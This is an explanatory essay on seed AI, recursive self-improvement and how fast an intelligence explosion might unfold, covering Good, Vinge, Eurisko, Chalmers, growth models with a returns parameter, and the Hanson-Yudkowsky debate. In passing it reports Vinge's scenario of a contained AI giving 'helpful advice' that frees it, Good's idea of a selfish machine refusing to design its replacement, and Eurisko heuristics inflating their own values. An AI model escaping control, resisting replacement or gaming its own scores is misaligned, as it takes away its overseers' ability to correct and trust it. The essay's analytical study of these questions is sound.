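# How fast a self-improving AI might take off, and what its builders owe the rest of us

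## What a seed AI is, and where the idea came from

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and improve its own workings. It starts below the level its makers want and reaches that level by redesigning itself, with each version better than the last at producing the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, used the term around 2000 for a machine he hoped to build within the decade, but the underlying idea goes back to the early 1960s. If it works, it raises the practical question of how quickly such a machine could go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and the moral question of what its builders owe everyone else.

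Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. For it to count as recursive, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that the system get better at improving itself. His counterexample is an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a gain of 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more the gains reach zero. Buying extra memory doesn't count either, because it doesn't make the system better at designing memory. The AI can rewrite itself or build a separate successor, so long as the result is better at the next round of improvement.

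### Good's argument and Vinge's additions

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

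The early steps of Good's argument are close to true by definition, but "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that designs better than people do will produce something better than people would have produced. An explosion also requires each gain to lead to another of comparable size, and Good offered no argument that it would. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but guessed that it did not.

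That essay also describes a more practical version of the route. Good suggested that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

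B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers that there was no reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. By 1965 Good had replied that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. On this view, machines would pass through human level rather than stop there. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, but added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative.

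Good said little about how long the explosion would last. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasised its speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) expected minds greater than human to create still more intelligent minds on ever shorter time scales. He thought the runaway might take place "in the blink of an eye" and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working and people living before it cannot forecast what comes after. John von Neumann had earlier used the word in conversation about technological progress in general.

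Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed routes to it other than a computer that "wakes up": large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge disagreed most sharply with Good about whether the machine Good described would be docile. He held that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to free it. He also didn't expect laws to stop the work, since every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever gets it first.

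Vinge's case for the speed of the change rests mainly on an analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow the Singularity. He also wrote that the prediction could fail if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of hardware design, because progress in computing would then level off and the runaway would never start.

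### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

A decade before Vinge's paper, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already built a program that altered part of itself. According to contributors to LessWrong, a forum and wiki with a long-standing interest in AI risk, his doctoral project, AM (the Automated Mathematician), used hundreds of hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb, to modify small pieces of code in the programming language Lisp and look for interesting mathematical concepts. AM had some success and then failed. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat attributed the failure to AM's inability to discover new heuristics.

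Eurisko was meant to discover heuristics. Its heuristics were pieces of Lisp code, so one heuristic could modify another. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the procedure, drawing on Lenat's papers. Some heuristics spliced, changed or combined the code of others, and could be modified in turn. Many of the results caused errors when they ran, and Eurisko discarded those and continued. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a heuristic changed the rule "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes".

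A program that changes its own rules has to observe whether each change helps. According to *The Nature of Heuristics* (1981), a technical report from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, the easiest fields to observe are mathematics, programming and games, which fit entirely inside the machine. Because a program can also record its own running, it could study heuristics too.

Eurisko's best-known result came from the game Traveller. In one variant, players design fleets of warships under a thick book of rules, and the designs nearly decide the battles in advance. Eurisko designed ships, simulated a battle, analysed the outcome, adjusted the fleets and fought again. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* compares this procedure to natural selection. Eurisko learned how easily a ship could carry enough armour to withstand energy guns. One of its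 odder finds was a tiny, unarmoured, very agile ship that the big guns of a nearly victorious fleet could not hit, so a fleet that included it could never quite lose. Eurisko also worked on electronics. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reported three experiments on three-dimensional devices, which produced some novel designs and design rules.

Lenat guided Eurisko's work, according to a passage that a commenter posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, and that appears to come from Lenat's paper. Each morning, after the program had run all night, he went through the results, weeded out heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The split is his own estimate, and no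 experiment separated the two contributions.

The daily weeding is probably the best clue to why Eurisko stalled. The program could generate new rules, but it relied on a person to tell the good from the bad, and its ability to judge them did not improve as the rules accumulated. Some heuristics also assigned themselves undeserved high values. The program depended on fields that a computer could represent completely, which excluded most of the world. Yudkowsky, who regarded Eurisko as in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, added that it had no general intelligence. These explanations remain inferences. Lenat's code did not become public until his death in 2023, so for four decades outsiders could not rerun the program to find out where the improvement stopped.

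### What the Singularity Institute set out to build

In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he kept revising into 2001, Yudkowsky (1999) called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI and set out a programme for going further. The new seed AI would be "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to do so again, until it surpassed people. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-understanding is the demanding part. A seed AI would know what its parts were for, whereas Eurisko changed its code by trial and error.

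The plan had a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, because Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would give someone the means to destroy humanity. He wanted a friendly superhuman intelligence in place first, but he was not forecasting that the work would be done by then. The early version of the plan called for a public, open-source AI architecture and an industry around it, which would begin by selling AI as a tool for programmers. A nonprofit institute would fund the first prototype and later the final project, starting with one or two full-time developers and growing to a couple of dozen staff once it found a major sponsor.

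The strategy changed when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000. Yudkowsky now believed that a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had supposed. The new plan replaced the open-source effort and the industry with a private research team that would design the seed AI in three stages.

*Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute published in June 2001, dealt with what such a team would have to get right. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for AI that benefits people without harming them, and stays that way however far it improves itself. The Institute's emphasis later shifted further. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research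 Institute, or MIRI.

### Takeoff, hard and soft

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Writers classify takeoffs by how long they last, but disagree on the boundaries.

The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* defines a hard takeoff as one in which a mind goes from human-equivalent intelligence, or less, to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". In the same book's table of assumptions, Yudkowsky gives the time as "weeks or hours". The table contrasts this with a "slow takeoff" of "months or years", but that figure covers only the time to transhumanity, a level substantially above the human one, while the hard takeoff figure covers the time to superintelligence.

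The LessWrong entry on the subject defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. A four-month takeoff would be hard by LessWrong's definition and slow by Yudkowsky's. In practice, the important distinction is whether people outside the system have time to notice and correct a fault. A hard takeoff in this sense lasts hours to weeks, which is too short, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades, which is long enough. A takeoff could be soft because the AI's learning methods need more computing power than exists, or because the AI has to wait for the results of physical experiments.

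### From minds written in code to minds trained on data

The texts of 2000 and 2001 assume that people will write a mind much as they write other software. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need a tremendous amount of original coding and design. He rejected the view, which he attributed to earlier schools of AI research, that a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware or knowledge would be enough.

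The field has since moved much closer to the recipe he rejected. Large companies now build the most capable systems by training them. Engineers write a comparatively short program that sets up an artificial neural network and a procedure for adjusting it. The procedure then tunes billions of numerical settings, using vast quantities of text and other data as well as rewards for doing tasks well. The resulting abilities lie in those numbers, which no one can read as a programmer reads source code. Good came closer to this approach in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child.

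A trained model improves AI mostly by helping people build the next model, rather than by rewriting its own code. It writes software, runs experiments, and produces or grades training data, and the company then trains a successor. In 2015 Yampolskiy distinguished direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from the indirect kind, in which human scientists use ever better software to develop better AI. He doubted that the indirect kind was self-improvement at all while the scientists themselves stayed the same. His doubt loses force as AI takes over more of their work. In this respect, Yudkowsky's first plan, in which the AI starts as a programmer's assistant, looks more like present practice than the private project that replaced it.

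Who counts as "the programmers" has also changed since the early texts. In *Creating Friendly AI* they are a small team who write the system, know its design, answer its questions about right and wrong, and can alter its goals early in its development. No single group at a present-day AI company does all of this. Researchers design the training procedure, other staff choose the data and write the rules of conduct the model should learn, and contractors rate its answers. Testers probe the result, executives decide whether to train and release it, and earlier models write some of the code. A duty that Yudkowsky gave the programmers in 2001 would now fall on people who each have only part of the knowledge and control he assumed.

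## When self-improvement would sustain itself

Good's intelligence explosion keeps going only if each gain leads to another of similar size, which he assumed without argument. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the argument in 2010, and researchers have since expressed the question as an equation with a threshold.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine ability. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

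1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers's premises imply that there will be AI++. He cautiously defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

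The case for AI itself rests mainly on brain emulation. The brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulation that behaves like a person counts as AI. Chalmers added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. The main objection to the emulation argument is that something nonmechanical in the brain affects behaviour in ways that no simulation could capture. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but didn't rule it out. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom challenged the evolutionary argument in a commentary on his article. Intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and anyone who asks about it necessarily lives in a place where it did. Partly for this reason, *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) gave the evolutionary argument a secondary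 role.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Nor is brain emulation, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. The objection to this premise is therefore that the first AI might come from a method that isn't extendible. Chalmers answered that emulated brains running on fast hardware could still help people find a better method. The objection is also much weaker now that companies build their most capable systems by machine learning.

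To argue that AI+ would lead to AI++, Chalmers made explicit an assumption in Good's reasoning. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the amount by which it is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀. If every system in the series can create another that is ahead of it by at least δ, then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and enough steps add up to superintelligence. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because 49 generations, each 10 per cent more capable than the last, are enough for a hundredfold increase.

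The thesis fails if returns diminish. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. If gains keep halving, the total never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made an objection of this kind, and Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a gap of at least δ at every step. Shrinking gains would therefore make a premise false, but they wouldn't expose a flaw in the logic. Chalmers is right about this, but the premise still needs support.

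Chalmers's evidence for the premise is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average human, who designs nothing of importance. This example isn't enough to support the thesis because it compares individual people, whereas the thesis concerns a long series of designers, each of whom starts after the previous ones have made the easier improvements.

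A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a useful parody of Good's argument. If people trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect that. As Chalmers noted, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another need not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the human brain may limit what any pupil can learn. Good's argument has the same form, so its form alone can't make an intelligence explosion likely. The proportionality thesis is doubtful for teaching, so the argument works only if something about designing AI makes the thesis true for AI. Chalmers thought that the success of his case might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries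 on his article focused on it.

Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing. The argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that grows in step with the ability to create systems that have more of it. Other capacities would grow too if they correlate with programming. Skill at science might, while a capacity for happiness probably would not. An explosion could then fail to happen because no ability amplifies itself, because the one that does is not correlated with anything people care about, or because a defeater prevents it. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue.

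*Against the singularity hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Chalmers's steps alone don't imply this, because they state how capable each generation becomes but not how quickly it arrives. He covered the timing with a separate assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

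### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. It asks how much extra thinking an AI gets back, and how soon, if it spends its thinking on improving its own thinking. To show why both the amount and the timing matter, Yudkowsky describes the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which took place in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942.

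When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions is called k. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Adding bricks raises k because a neutron has more chances to hit a uranium atom before it leaves the pile. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then drew one rod out in stages. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the last pull, the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

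That pile had a k of 1.0006. It grew slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, when fission products broke down. If the pile had reached the same k on its prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nobody could have predicted this from a graph of the pile's past behaviour. Fermi knew it because he understood uranium atoms, and Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well.

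He said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy. Uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI might find ways around an obstacle. But the comparison distinguishes the return on each round of self-improvement from the time the round takes, which Chalmers's argument does not do. An AI that could rewrite its own software, or buy time on more computers, would get its returns sooner than one that had to wait for new chip factories.

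Yudkowsky then sketched three positions on the size of the return, as points along a spectrum:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each steady gain in performance. An AI that invests an amount of work w might then get back only log(w), and reinvesting the proceeds would add almost nothing. If w is 1,000, the natural logarithm gives a return of 6.908, and reinvestment raises it to 6.915.
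- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy already consists of intelligent agents reinvesting what they earn, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would take over the work bit by bit and raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
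- **Explosion (prompt k well above 1).** Evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could, so human growth curves are a poor guide.

Each position draws on different evidence, none of it from AI research. Yudkowsky called his summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified". He proposed that all sides formalize their return curves so that historical evidence could count against some of them.

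### A growth model with a threshold

Economists already had an equation for research that gets harder as it goes along. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe economic growth, and several writers on AI now use it with A standing for the quality of AI software and R for research effort:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the software improves, and c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, the percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent every time A doubles.

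With a fixed number of human researchers, then, percentage growth keeps falling. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially only because the population did. AI could supply the additional researchers instead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems expand the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems.

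Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows how to put the loop into the equation. In Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI labour equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so if computing power stays fixed, R rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives, with a new constant k:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where the returns parameter r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, one doubling of effort produces two doublings of quality, which supply more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.8, it produces only 0.8 of a doubling,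 which supplies too little.

Researchers do find the easy ideas first, which is why β is greater than zero. In the model, this prevents an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ.

Two invented cases show how much depends on the exponents. In both, the first doubling of A takes 6 months, and each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.625 |
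|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter r | 2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 10th doubling | 8 days | 13 months |
| All ten doublings | about 20 months | about 91 months |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times better. With r at 2, they take less than two years and the pace is still rising. With r at 0.8, they take over seven and a half years and the pace is falling, although a thousandfold improvement in that time would still be a very large change. Progress slows when r is below 1, but it doesn't stop.

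Ord cautions that these equations describe a labour explosion, in which more and more AI researchers of the same ability go to work, because A measures how efficiently software turns computing power into research labour. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent, which nobody has yet modelled properly.

### Why no real system reaches infinity

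With r at 2, the lengths of the doublings form a geometric series. The first ten take 19.8 months and all the rest take about three weeks more, so A becomes infinite at 20.5 months. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen.

Ord traces the problem to the assumption that improvement is continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. Actual AI research goes in rounds, in which human or AI researchers have to find an improvement, test it and build it into a new system before that system can contribute to the research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so A remains finite however fast the gains grow.

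For A to become infinite in finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to an infinite time. Ord's examples show that how quickly the rounds shorten matters much more than the size of the gains. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, A never becomes infinite in finite time, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A, but if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, A does, even if that round adds only 1/n.

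It seems very unlikely that the time each round of AI research takes could shrink to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can redesign the scaffold (the surrounding software that a model works through) in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

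A minimum generation time prevents the singularity, but it makes little difference at first and leaves most of the danger. Suppose again that r is 2, and that each round yields one doubling and takes at least a month. The ten doublings then take about 22 months instead of 20. After that, A doubles every month instead of accelerating towards infinity.

Growth would also eventually reach a ceiling, which might be set by the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data or intelligence itself. Ord stresses that an explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence. He finds it plausible that progress would begin as a steady exponential at human speed, accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

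### Explosion, speed-up or fizzle

Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops with different outcomes. AI's abilities might explode, progress might speed up by some multiple, or the gains might quickly fizzle out.

In a lasting explosion, the growth rate keeps rising from one round to the next until the loop meets a limit. A one-time speed-up makes progress faster without changing the shape of the curve. For example, AI might turn the path A(t) that human researchers would have followed into A(10t), which packs a decade of progress into each year. In a fizzle, such as when an AI repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, each gain leads to a smaller one until the gains nearly stop. Ord is mainly concerned with whether an explosion heads for a singularity or merely grows faster than any exponential. Once he takes the length of the rounds into account, he considers the latter the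 default.

These outcomes would be hard to tell apart in the early stages, because a one-time speed-up also brings rising growth rates while AI is taking over the work. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If that pattern continued, the measure would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though rising rates like these would point to a singularity under the simple equation. Measurements over a limited stretch can't show whether a singularity lies ahead unless one assumes a particular equation, because slow growth in one range can make up for fast growth in another. A measured r above 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence for an explosion.

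### Whether one number can stand for research ability

The growth equation represents all research ability as a single quantity, and it isn't obvious which quantity to use. Ord gives the example of chess, where the usual ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress looks linear in the ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Models that define A as efficiency avoid this problem because computing power has natural units, but they have a different one.

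The standard equation treats research effort as a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI would match an excellent one. Tadepalli considers this implausible and replaces the single total with two quantities.

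In his model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. He shows that when computing power and the number of human researchers are fixed, an explosion lasts only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

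If only efficiency improves quickly, AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, but people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, if people still have to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output to at most about six times what people could produce alone. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do more and more kinds of task, but the same computers have to cover all of them, so the number of automated researchers never grows.

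Each requirement has its own returns parameter:

r_E = λη/β  and  r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ per cent. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. An explosion happens only if both r_E and r_C exceed 1. It can happen while humans still do some tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

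Tadepalli estimates r_C at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), using the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. For r_E, he divides the logarithm of the yearly growth in AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold, by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. This gives 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). At these central values an explosion would happen, but lowering r_E by about 6 per cent would prevent it.

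Tadepalli also drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their ranges of uncertainty. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent only the capability condition held, and in 7 per cent only the efficiency condition. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since r_E was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws.

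The model only partly addresses the objection about Radford. Within any one task, quantity can still substitute for quality, so enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction count for as much as one excellent choice. An AI with better research judgement than any person appears only as a gain in efficiency, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an intelligence explosion. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could itself be a bottleneck. And because it assumes that people always do some of the tasks, it can't show what would happen after full automation.

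### Published estimates of r

Others have estimated r for whole fields of software without separating capability from efficiency. Tadepalli's comparison includes *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which draws on several fields, and *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which relies on computer vision. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses computer chess. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives figures for language models and vision.

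| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values lie above 1, so the evidence slightly favours an explosion. But only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and the chess estimate is below it. The data also come from years in which people did nearly all the research and computing power grew rapidly. An explosion driven by software would have to continue after AI took over the research and without that growth in computing power, and there are no data on what r would be under those conditions.

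Much of the spread comes from disagreement over how fast AI becomes more efficient. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of this rate. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The lowest, 2.6-fold over the eleven years to 2023, counts only improvements that work at any scale of computing. Assuming the same growth in research staff, the highest estimate gives an r of about 1.4 and the lowest about 0.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. He calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

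## Hard, soft and local takeoff

A takeoff with r well above 1 could still last decades or days. In the earlier example with r at 2, ten doublings took 20 months because the first took 6 months. If the first had taken 6 days, all ten would have taken about 20 days. The growth model also treats the world's AI as one quantity, so it can't show whether a single project would get far ahead of the others.

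### Duration, shape and spread

The terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff combine three questions. The first is how long the takeoff lasts. The second is whether ability jumps from a low level to a high one or climbs steeply through every level in between. The third is whether one project leaves the rest of the world behind (a local takeoff) or many projects advance together.

A takeoff can be fast, continuous and worldwide at once. Suppose ten companies in several countries use AI to do their research, and each buys, copies or rediscovers the others' improvements within a day. The first doubling of ability takes ten days, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. Ability then grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings, which take about 45 days, too little time for most legislatures to pass a law. The growth is still continuous, because even on the last day ability rises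 by only about two-thirds. No company gets far ahead, since one that is a day behind the leader always has more than half the leader's ability.

Other combinations are possible. A takeoff could be both local and soft if a company reinvested its profits and drew ahead of everyone else over twenty years. Or a single discovery might lift AI overnight from just below human ability to just above it, and decades of slow progress might follow.

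Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added to the confusion by popularising "slow takeoff" as a name for a continuous rise. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that "slow" ordinarily refers to calendar time, and that a smooth takeoff might well be over sooner than an abrupt one. Useful early systems attract money and help with research, so later systems arrive earlier.

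### The debate of 2008

The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to raise the growth rate of the whole economy, and he accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how widely the gains would spread. He doubted that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from weaker than a single person to stronger than everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the long series of blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

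Yudkowsky's main precedent was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, yet only humans build spacecraft. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he took this as a hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He called it only a light hint, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many changes to accumulate.

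Hanson explained the same break differently. According to a list of his reasons that Muehlhauser posted, human and primate brains differ only modestly, and the difference at first allowed faster innovation rather than better performance. Humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. Culture plausibly has its own threshold, because knowledge builds up only once a species passes on more than it loses. On this account, the break came from many minds pooling their discoveries, so it is a poor precedent for one machine working alone or for a future jump in AI that already benefits from human culture through training on human writing.

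Yudkowsky put more weight on recursion, since an AI, unlike evolution or human engineers, could rewrite the process that improves it. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Spending the interest makes total returns grow linearly (y = mt), while using it to buy more bonds makes them grow exponentially (dy/dt = my). He argued that when a chain of such processes feeds back into itself, improvement should either die out or become extremely fast. For it to continue at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

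A commenter on the post pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation has no gap between slow and fast growth. The growth model supports this objection. With λ at 1, each doubling takes about 6 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.1, and about 8 per cent more if r is 0.9. Several published estimates of r are near that range. An AI could therefore cross the threshold and still improve at a human pace for years.

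Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse. Hanson had imagined a firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly "take over the world". Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He didn't think Engelbart had missed a key insight.

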